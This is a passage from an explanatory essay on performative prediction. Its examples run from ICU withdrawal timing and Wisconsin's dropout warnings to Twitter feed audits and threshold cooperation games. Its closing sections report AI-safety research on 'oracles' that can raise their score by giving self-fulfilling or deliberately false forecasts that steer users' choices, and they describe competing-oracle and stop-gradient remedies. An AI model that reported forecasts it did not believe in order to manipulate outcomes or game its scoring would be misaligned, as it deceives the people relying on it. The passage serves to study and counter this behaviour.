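The timing of the decision therefore matters. At the center that Elmer and colleagues studied, doctors who expected a poor neurological recovery withdrew life support at a median of 76 hours, while a quarter of the patients who did well took more than 91 hours to wake. Lagebrant reports an earlier median, 53 hours, among patients in a large international trial who had no formal prognosis, although neurological reasons for withdrawal were less common in that group. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. A newer trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, follows that rule, and the doctor who makes the prognosis gives no advice about withdrawal, which keeps the forecast separate from the decision.

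Many patients would have died whatever their doctors decided, so *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after treatment is withdrawn, doctors cannot tell from the death which kind of prophecy they made, so each such death can seem to confirm their judgment.

A model that learns from these deaths could make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine one that predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive it and die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival, a forecast that is perfectly calibrated and has a squared loss of zero. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of these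 patients, the hospital would never learn this from its records, because none of them would have received it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would help if some patients with bad forecasts still got treatment. If none did, there would be no data on how such patients do when treated.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

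*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023 to help schools keep students from dropping out. Each year, DEWS estimated every middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size.

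Students with an estimated chance below about 75.5% received a high-risk label, those above about 81.5% a low-risk label, and those in between a moderate-risk label. The department advised schools to help high-risk students first, for example through tutoring or counseling, but it did not require this or systematically record what help students received.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in an earlier evaluation.

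Successful help for high-risk students would lower the AUC, but the fall in the AUC here is weak evidence of such help. DEWS had far more than two groups of students, and schools were presumably helping some struggling students before it existed. The size of the fall also doesn't fit well, since by a rough calculation from the three labels, raising graduation by 5 points among all high-risk students would lower the AUC by only about 0.02.

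The forecasts were also too pessimistic. White students with an estimated chance of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help could produce a gap in that direction, but this one was much too large for extra tutoring to explain. Non-White students with the same graduation rate had estimates closer to 60%. The forecasts were therefore more accurate for non-White students, but a school that ranked students by score would have helped White students ahead of non-White students who were just as likely to drop out.

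To measure the effect of a warning, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of a cutoff, with nearly identical scores but different labels. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the warnings may have helped or done nothing. A gain of 5 points for all high-risk students, who were 11% of the total, would have raised the state's graduation rate by about half a point.

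These estimates include any harm from the labels. One former student told The Markup that labeling children "high risk" meant not giving them a chance. If a label discourages a student or lowers a teacher's expectations, the forecast could become self-fulfilling even while the school is trying to prevent the predicted outcome. The comparison measures only the net effect, and only for students near a cutoff.

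If the help did work, retraining would eventually have created the clinic's problem. Each DEWS model was trained on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results were known. If extra help led some students to graduate, later models would have rated similar students as lower risk, and those students might then have lost the help. This would have taken years, because the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

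More accurate forecasts might not have led to more graduations. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with all the available information and another with only facts about students' schools and districts. Each model's list of the 11% of students with the worst forecasts included some who went on to graduate on time. For every 1,000 students listed, 390 on the full model's list did not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the school-based model's list. But if help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 students from either list leads to 50 more graduates.

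That result depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested directly. The students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Ranking by school also makes it possible to direct money to whole schools, which Perdomo told The Markup was a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. But struggling students in good schools would be easy to miss. About 10% of students in the test data were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

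## Recommendation: predicting clicks and shaping what people click

A social media platform records almost everything its users do, but a click or a reply is much weaker evidence of a user's welfare than survival is evidence of a patient's. A user's welfare here means how much they value, on reflection, what they saw. Researchers usually measure this by asking users. The platform can therefore predict clicks accurately without giving people what they would choose on reflection. Its feed may also change what people click on later.

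### How a feed ranks posts

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements. To rank the candidates, it predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways, and adds up the probabilities with weights:

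score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(reply) + w₃ × Pr(watch the video) + …

In April 2023, Twitter used ten predictions of how a user would respond to a post, including whether they would repost it or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, that post scores 0.154. A second post with a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30, so it ranks higher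 even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

The platform can check its probabilities against what users do and make them more accurate by retraining, but it can't check the weights this way because they express how much it wants each kind of response.

### Clicking on what one would rather skip

People often click on things they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

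Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
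- p is the probability that an item grabs system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only while system 1 keeps taking over, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Therefore

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

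net gain per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net gain would be negative, the user doesn't visit. The table uses W = 1 and v = 1.5, and starts from q = 0.9.

| Content | Items per visit | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interests system 2 for longer, q = 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| More moreish, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still, p = 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more again, p = 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

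The platform sees the number of items in a visit but not the user's net gain, which can be 7.5 or zero for visits of 15 items. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behavior, not from greed.

Moreish content can be good for users if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's net gain then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so engagement is a good guide to the gain over that range. Above 0.5, visits keep getting longer but the gain shrinks, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and visits average almost 19 items.

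### The reply that unhappy users leave

High engagement doesn't ensure high welfare, even though unhappy users can leave. Users in the model leave as soon as they expect a visit to leave them worse off, but this guarantees only that they are no worse off than they would be elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that maximizes engagement (p = 5/6 in the table) leaves the user with a net gain of exactly zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user goes from using the platform more than ever to quitting "cold turkey".

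Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. We would expect this if many users were close to leaving, though it could have other causes. The model also favors platforms in one respect, because it assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go. People who are too optimistic could keep coming back even if the visits leave them worse off.

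The defender has a stronger case with retention, meaning whether people still use the platform months later. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that platforms can retain more users by including answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" in their rankings. So people seem to stay longer with feeds that suit them. But if survey answers improve retention, clicks and watch time alone missed something that users cared about.

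### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people posts they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, many of whom took part more than once, and collected 1,730 responses. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all these posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

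Compared with the most recent posts, the ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the author's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers angrier (0.27), slightly happier (0.12) and more negative about their own political opponents (0.17). An earlier and longer version of the study, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) published under the same title, gives some of the results as percentages:

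| | Most recent posts | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts that express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts hostile to the author's opponents | 37% | 44% |
| Political posts the reader did not want | 16% | 22% |
| All posts the reader did not want | 13% | 13% |
| All posts the reader wanted | 63% | 65% |

Overall, people liked the ranked posts slightly better than the most recent ones, so the audit doesn't show that they would be better off without the algorithm. But the political posts it picked were angrier, and people wanted them less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but time spent doesn't show this problem, which a simple survey question could reveal.

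The researchers then built a third feed by taking each person's 20 or so posts and keeping the ten that the person had most wanted to see. This feed had only 0.11 standard deviations more anger than the most recent posts, and only 0.05 more hostility. Average satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for Twitter's ranking. Part of that gain is automatic, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the posts and to score them.

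Hostility fell in this feed mainly because people rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side still made up 33% of political posts, compared with 34% in Twitter's ranking, and posts from the other side became rarer. People did not feel significantly better about their opponents than they did with Twitter's ranking. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore reinforce what they already believe.

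Taking half a point off the score of every hostile post seems to help. The penalty is enough to break ties but never enough to put an unwanted post above a wanted one. When Milli and colleagues applied it, attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political posts, and people were just as satisfied.

These alternative feeds could draw on only about 20 posts per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm, whereas a platform can choose from millions. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

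Even a ranking that matched people's considered preferences might not help them most. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who confuses the best of three routes with the second best 10% of the time. If an app shares her true ranking and shows her the top two, she still chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If it ranks the routes differently and shows her the best and the worst, she always chooses the best. A feed could help in the same way by leaving out posts that tempt people away from better ones.

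### Replies to posts people dislike

People often reply to a post because they object to it, so a ranking system that gives replies heavy weight can end up showing them more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues looked for signs of this among 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed.

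People's values matched those in the posts of accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values that people held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication, Republicans' values very slightly matched those in the promoted posts.

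Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, while replies fitted them much less well. Only 6.8% of these actions were replies, but if a reply counts 27 times as much as any other action, replies make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some users, especially Democrats, may be caught in a loop in which they reply to posts they dislike and then see more of them. They haven't tested this with an experiment, and they recorded 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies.

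### A simulation of drifting tastes

In a loop like this, the feed changes what people see, while their tastes might stay the same. An invented simulation shows what can happen if tastes change too. Suppose 60% of a person's clicks go to football videos and 40% to cooking videos. Each month the platform retrains on the previous month's clicks and forecasts the share p that will go to football. Its ranking favors the topic with the higher forecast, so football's share of the feed is

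s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The person gradually comes to like what they see often, and their taste moves a fifth of the way toward the feed each month:

new taste = 0.8 × old taste + 0.2 × s

| Month | Forecast for football | Football's share of the feed | Football's share of clicks | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 62% | 0.236 |
| 6 | 72% | 87% | 75% | 0.189 |
| 12 | 88% | 98% | 90% | 0.088 |
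| 24 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0.008 |

If the person's taste had stayed at 60%, the best possible forecast would have had a loss of 0.24 every month. The platform started with the correct figure for that taste, so the whole improvement comes from the person becoming easier to predict. Someone who starts at 40% ends up watching almost nothing but cooking, so two people whose tastes were 20 points apart end up 98 points apart.

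Retraining does this without anyone at the platform intending it. A platform that set out to lower its future loss would show only football from the first month, and the person would reach 90% in about six months instead of twelve. Whether this person is worse off depends on whether we judge by their old taste or their new one, a problem that also arises with AI assistants.

The result depends on people coming to like what they often see. If they got bored instead, moving away from the feed at the same rate, their taste would drift back toward an even split and the loss would rise to 0.25.

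### What experiments on real feeds found

Several studies found less influence than critics of these platforms expected. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through outside links and their own subscriptions, although many people had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

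*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

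Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

- The share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25.2%, compared with 19.6% among those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- People were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- The share who followed at least one conservative account was 11.7%, compared with 8.0%.

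Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these things significantly, probably because people keep following the accounts they started following while the algorithm was on. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm would have found 60% more posts by conservative accounts if they had switched back.

The basic distribution map leaves out the effects of earlier predictors, but on X, what people see and think under the chronological feed seems to depend on whether they have used the algorithmic feed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused.

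The evidence isn't conclusive, because people had chosen their original feed themselves, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The effects were modest, around 0.1 standard deviations for most combined measures of opinion, and seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party allegiance, hostility between the parties or well-being, and a shift toward conservative opinions is not in itself a gain or loss of welfare.

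However, changing what people see in their feeds can affect hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, and this changed how people felt about the other side. Platforms may also lose little by showing fewer hostile posts. In a trial by Piccardi and colleagues that Milli and colleagues mention, ranking such posts lower did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

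Feeds can therefore shift some opinions by a few points within weeks, but the experiments show little sign of the near-total change in the football simulation. They lasted for weeks or a few months, so they can't rule out a slower drift.

### How far a platform can move its users

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called *performative power*. Let z(u) be the data of user u as things stand, and let z_f(u) be what they would be if the platform made some change f to its algorithm. Then

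P = the maximum, over all changes f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

The data can be clicks, purchases, opinions or anything else of interest, and the investigator chooses how to measure distance. Performative power limits how much a platform can gain by steering. If performative power is zero, the platform can lower its loss only by learning. But performative power measures how far the data can move and not in which direction, so a platform with a lot of it could make its users either better or worse off.

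Nobody can try every possible change, but the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an experiment on online search, in which a browser extension rearranged people's results. Consistently moving the top result down distorted the traffic to it by as much as 66%. They use this to estimate Google's power over a shopping comparison site, with three assumptions:

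- The site gets 80% of its search referrals from Google.
- It ranks among the top two results for 70% of those referrals.
- The average effect is 80% as large as the one for the top position.

The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 30% of the site's traffic. The 0.66 comes from an experiment, but the other inputs are illustrative.

The X experiment gives a similar bound for a feed. Switching the algorithm on lowered positive views of Zelensky by 7.4 points among people who had used the chronological feed, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, so X had at least about that much power over this group's opinion of him. The group made up roughly a quarter of the sample, which implies at least 1.8 points across all participants. The true figure could be much higher, because opposite changes of opinion cancel out in an average, and because X could make far larger changes than switching between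 two existing feeds.

Competition can reduce this power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two platforms with perfectly interchangeable services have no performative power, because users can switch without losing anything. Switching social networks is much harder, since people who leave one may lose touch with the accounts they follow there.

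## Public forecasts: several accurate answers with different consequences

A public forecast reaches a whole group at once, unlike a feed, which shows each user different posts. People often respond to such a forecast by working out what everyone else will do. Suppose many supporters of a small party will vote for it only if it has a chance of winning seats. If a poll puts the party at 4%, most of them vote for someone else and it gets 4%. If the poll puts it at 20%, they vote for it and it gets 20%. Either poll would be exactly right. The 1954 argument guarantees at least one such forecast if people's responses don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes, but there can be several, and accuracy is no basis for choosing among them.

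With polls, people will disagree about which result is better. The comparison is easier in a game where everyone's payoff is known.

### Three people and two true forecasts

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, use a game called the collective risk dilemma, a simple model of problems such as containing an epidemic or limiting climate change. Everyone starts with an endowment B and decides whether to cooperate, which costs a share c of it. If at least t people cooperate, the group is safe. If fewer do, everyone risks losing their endowment with probability r. When k people cooperate, the expected payoffs are

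defector: B if k ≥ t, and (1 − r)B if k < t

cooperator: the defector's payoff minus cB

If c is smaller than r, a self-interested person cooperates only when exactly t − 1 others will, because their own contribution saves the group only in that case.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have an endowment of 1. Cooperating costs 0.3, and everyone has a 50% chance of losing everything unless two of them cooperate. A forecaster announces who will cooperate, and all three believe it.

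| Forecast | Who then cooperates | People predicted correctly | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 3 of 3 | 1.5 |
| Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben | 3 of 3 | 2.4 |
| Only Ana | Ben and Cleo | None | 2.4 |
| All three | Nobody | None | 1.5 |

If the forecast is that nobody will cooperate, nobody does, because a lone cooperator would pay 0.3 and save no one. If the forecast is that only Ana and Ben will cooperate, each of them expects one other cooperator and contributes because their own contribution is needed, while Cleo expects two and keeps her money. Both forecasts have zero loss, so both are stable and both are performative optima. But everyone is better off under the second. The expected payoffs are 0.7 each for Ana and Ben and 1 for Cleo, compared with 0.5 each when nobody cooperates.

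The forecaster also decides who contributes. The forecasts "Ana and Cleo" and "Ben and Cleo" would come true too, with the same total, but a different person would benefit without contributing.

### Retraining for accuracy

A forecaster who retrains for accuracy predicts that everyone will do what they did last time. In the three-person game, this leads to a good outcome if the first forecast names one or two people, and a bad one if it names nobody or everybody.

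The odds are much worse in a larger group. Suppose five out of ten people must cooperate. A forecast that exactly five particular people will cooperate comes true. If the forecast names only four, the other six cooperate, because each of them expects to be the fifth. The next forecast therefore names those six, everyone concludes that the group can manage without them, and nobody cooperates. Every other starting number leads immediately to nobody cooperating. If all starting numbers from 0 to 10 are equally likely, retraining ends with no cooperation 10 times out of 11. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, it does so 100 times out of 101.

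Góis and colleagues prove this for a randomly chosen first forecast when everyone belongs to one group and fully trusts the forecaster. The probability of zero cooperation after two rounds is at least 1 − O(1/N), where N is the size of the group, so a better outcome becomes less likely as the group grows. In simulations where people interact only with their neighbors in a network, groups in larger networks also spent more of their time below the threshold.

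The theorem probably exaggerates how easily real cooperation collapses. People in the game cooperate only when they expect their own choice to decide the outcome. That almost never happens in a large group, yet millions of people vote and get vaccinated. A forecaster who knew anything about the group also wouldn't choose the first forecast at random. But these details don't affect the reason for the failure, which is that retraining stops at the first accurate forecast it reaches, even if everyone would prefer another.

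### How a forecaster loses and regains trust

Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to success. Suppose Ben knows Ana and Cleo, but they don't know each other. Each person's group now consists of themselves and the people they know, and two thirds of a group must cooperate to keep that person safe. Ana is therefore safe only if she and Ben both cooperate, Cleo is safe only if she and Ben both cooperate, and Ben is safe if any two of the three cooperate. Keeping everyone safe takes all three. But if Ben hears that Ana and Cleo will both cooperate, he won't, because he expects to be safe anyway. When people fully believe the forecaster, the only forecast that comes true is that nobody will cooperate.

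A slightly false forecast can save all three. If the forecaster announces that Ben and Cleo will cooperate and Ana probably won't, Ben thinks he is needed, so he cooperates. Ana cooperates too because she expects Ben to.

The cost is Ben's trust. In the full model, people weigh the forecast against their own expectations. Let τ be the probability Ben gives to the forecaster's being the better guide, F the probability the forecast gave to what Ana and Cleo actually did, and E the probability Ben's own expectations gave to it. After each round,

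new τ = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)E)

Suppose Ben starts with 50% trust and privately thinks each of the others is 80% likely to cooperate. The forecaster always chooses the least misleading forecast that will get all three to cooperate. If no forecast can do that, it predicts that nobody will cooperate.

| Round | Published chance that Ana cooperates | Who cooperates | Ben's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
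| 1 | 12% | All three | 16% |
| 2 | 0% | Nobody | 82% |
| 3 | 34% | All three | 71% |
| 4 | 29% | All three | 53% |
| 5 | 15% | All three | 21% |
| 6 | 0% | Nobody | 87% |

Ben's trust recovers when the forecaster correctly predicts a collective failure that Ben didn't expect. Góis and colleagues show that a cycle of losing and regaining trust is the best policy for a forecaster who wants as many successful groups as possible and gives each round 40% to 50% of the weight of the one before. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would predict failure every time, and Ben's trust would approach 100%.

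Góis and colleagues also trained neural networks as forecasters for 20 people in a network, over games of 20 rounds. Forecasters trained for accuracy could reach perfect accuracy, but very few groups succeeded unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. Accounting for people's responses during training made little difference. Forecasters trained for welfare got more groups past the threshold, but their forecasts were less accurate. At a threshold of 50%, the researchers traced a range of compromises between accuracy and welfare. When the threshold was high but below 100%, even training for welfare achieved little, perhaps because no forecast could have brought success.

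Training for welfare also required knowing how people decide and how their trust changes. When training left out the effect of forecasts on trust, cooperation peaked at around 0.4, fell to around 0.1 and did not recover. A real forecaster would have to estimate both from data.

### Predicting the response or judging the effect

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published "Report 9", which predicted that Covid-19 would overwhelm Britain's health service within weeks without drastic action. White's *How models change the world* recounts that the government changed course within days. The restrictions that followed made the predicted disaster less likely, so later case numbers alone are not enough to judge whether the model was right about what would have happened without the restrictions.

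The philosopher Donal Khosrowi describes two views of how to handle such effects. On the *mitigation* view, the forecaster should include people's response in the model and publish a forecast that will still be accurate after they have reacted. On the *appraisal* view, people should judge a model partly by the effects of publishing it. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch, 2021) takes the second view, arguing that an epidemic model can succeed by changing the course of the epidemic, even if that makes its predictions less accurate.

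The two views can recommend different forecasts. Suppose a city will have 10,000 hospital admissions next month if nobody changes their behavior, and each admission in the published forecast prevents 0.6 of an admission because people become more careful:

admissions = 10,000 − 0.6 × forecast

A forecast of 10,000 hospital admissions leads to 4,000, so it is far too high. Under the mitigation view, the forecaster publishes 6,250, and 6,250 people are admitted. The accurate forecast therefore leads to 2,250 more admissions than the inaccurate one.

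### The case against steering

Avoiding infection can also harm people, for example through lost income and loneliness, so the example does not show that the city should publish the higher number. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, who reject the appraisal view, argue that a model should help the public and its representatives weigh these harms against the benefits. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to make people more careful has already made that judgment for them, using the scientist's own values. Winsberg and Harvard conclude that changing people's behavior is never a legitimate purpose for a model.

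In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) develops the objection that a scientist who secretly uses a forecast to change behavior hides the real purpose of publishing it, takes over a decision that belongs to others, and may harm people who would have chosen differently. Ortmann then argues against part of this objection.

Steering can also reduce public trust. Suppose that after the forecast of 10,000 proves too high, people respond half as strongly to later ones. The next forecast of 10,000 then leads to 7,000 admissions, more than under the accurate policy. If later waves go the same way, both policies total 25,000 admissions after four waves, and the accurate policy has the lower total after that. The size of this effect is unknown, but Ortmann cites a study that largely attributes Covid models' overestimates to people's changed behavior, so even honest forecasters face this problem.

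White and colleagues accept much of this. They would judge a model's effects only afterwards and don't want scientists to choose a model for the effects they hope it will have. Ortmann finds this unworkable, since scientists who expect their forecast to change behavior would have to act as if they had no such expectation. In *Austinian Model Evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen goes further, arguing that a model's purpose can sometimes be to change the world, and that people can then judge the model by whether it succeeded.

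Another proposal, which Winsberg and Harvard favor, is to publish only conditional statements. A doctor can tell a patient, "If you exercise, you will live longer," and leave the decision to the patient. This works less well when the outcome depends on what many people expect of each other. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly announces that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. The announcement makes customers nervous, so withdrawals by only 5% are now enough to start a run.

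### Choosing between true forecasts

In the three-person game, the mitigation view doesn't determine which forecast to publish, so it doesn't by itself keep the forecaster's values out of the forecast. "Nobody will cooperate" and "Ana and Ben will cooperate" both account for people's response, and either comes true if published. Whatever rule the forecaster uses to choose between them, the choice determines whether the group's expected payoff is 1.5 or 2.4. Khosrowi himself argues that deciding to model the response is a value judgment, because it selects one social outcome over another.

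Ortmann argues that once a model is affecting people, scientists can only keep using it, replace it or say nothing, and each option, even silence, affects what happens next. His main example is climate change, which some researchers describe as a tragedy of the commons, in which every country gains by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec worries that governments will stop trying to cooperate if they believe this. Ortmann argues that scientists may then prefer a more hopeful model that fits the evidence equally well.

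The worry makes sense only if the tragedy model is wrong about climate change. If polluting were best for each country whatever the others did, self-interested governments would pollute under any forecast. If cooperating is instead best for a country when enough others join in, as in the threshold game, each government's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and a gloomy model can do harm. But the model might also alarm governments into cooperating, and Ortmann assumes that the harmful effect exists without measuring it.

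His argument shows that scientists can't avoid influencing the outcome, but it does not justify deceiving anyone. In the three-person game, the better forecast is true, and the forecaster can openly explain why they chose it. Góis and colleagues also rule out deliberately publishing a wrong prediction, but accept that different predictions can be equally correct. The hospital forecast and Ben's network are harder cases because the forecaster can improve the outcome only by publishing something false, and explaining the reason could destroy the effect.

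Khosrowi suggests that modelers' choices should not depend on which social outcome they personally want, and that institutions could leave decisions about outcomes to people with the authority to make them. For example, a city council could decide in advance that if several forecasts would each come true once published, its health department should publish the one with the fewest deaths. Ortmann doubts that modelers can separate modeling choices from choices about outcomes so cleanly. Even with such a rule, someone would still have to find all the forecasts that would come true.

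A forecast's influence also depends on who publishes it. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, argues that a forecast is dangerous when it has more influence than its quality justifies. His example is a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of national income is associated with negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error and serious flaws in the method. Competing forecasts can limit such influence, though van Basshuysen accepts that an exaggerated warning sometimes does more good than an accurate one.

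### AI advisers and self-confirming answers

AI safety researchers have had a similar debate about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the concern about their influence to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Suppose a company asks an oracle whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and the oracle answers that it almost certainly will. The company and other customers cancel their orders, and the supplier fails. The oracle's answer was correct, but it might have been equally correct if it had predicted that the supplier would survive.

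Training an oracle to get the best possible score rewards it for steering toward predictable outcomes. It may even give a forecast that differs from its own estimate of what will happen, as at the performative optimum in the coin example.

Treutlein and Hudson, in a post on the Alignment Forum, study a way to remove this incentive. As in ordinary retraining, the oracle adjusts its answer to fit the outcome without accounting for the answer's effect on that outcome (a *stop-gradient*). Training can then settle only on an answer that comes true. Treutlein and Hudson prove the same for a version of Armstrong's 2018 "backwards-facing" oracle, which learns from the outcomes of its past answers.

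The oracle then reports what it believes, but like any retrained predictor, it may settle on an answer that is bad for people. Treutlein and Hudson consider such an oracle safer than one that maximizes its score, but they think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it couldn't influence.

The stop-gradient can also fail. If engineers try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score, they may select a method that steers outcomes. An oracle might learn to search for self-fulfilling answers, or pursue a different goal in new situations than it did in training.

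### Two predictors in competition

Another way to limit an oracle's influence is to ask it what would happen under each possible action before choosing one. But a false prediction can still change that choice and raise the oracle's score. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and the other 25% of the time. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports the true probabilities, the user takes the first action and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it reports that the first action works only 20% of the time, the user takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

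Hudson's remedy is to ask two oracles and subtract each one's score from the other's:

score of oracle 1 = s(oracle 1's prediction) − s(oracle 2's prediction)

where s is the ordinary score. For each action, the user believes whichever prediction is more favorable, and then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose both oracles claim that the first action works only 20% of the time. The user takes the second action, and both oracles score zero. If one oracle switches to the truth, the user takes the first action. The honest oracle's ordinary score is then −0.69 on average and the other's is −0.92, so the honest oracle scores 0.22 overall. Neither oracle gains from making the world more predictable any longer, because that raises both ordinary scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither oracle can gain by changing only its own predictions, the user takes the action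 they truly prefer.

The proof assumes that both oracles have the true probabilities. Two systems trained on similar data could share the same mistake, and by its own estimates neither would gain from correcting it. The basic version also gives the oracles little incentive to report accurately on actions the user doesn't take, although an oracle that exaggerates too much gives the other a chance to outscore it. Training on the competitive score reduced manipulation in Hudson's experiments, but they used only a toy environment.

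The method also serves only the preferences of whoever uses it. A health ministry could ask two oracles what would follow each forecast it might publish, then publish the forecast that best protects the public. A bank could use the same method to find the interest rates that earn it the most, regardless of how they affect its borrowers.

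## AI assistants: learning preferences that the assistant also changes

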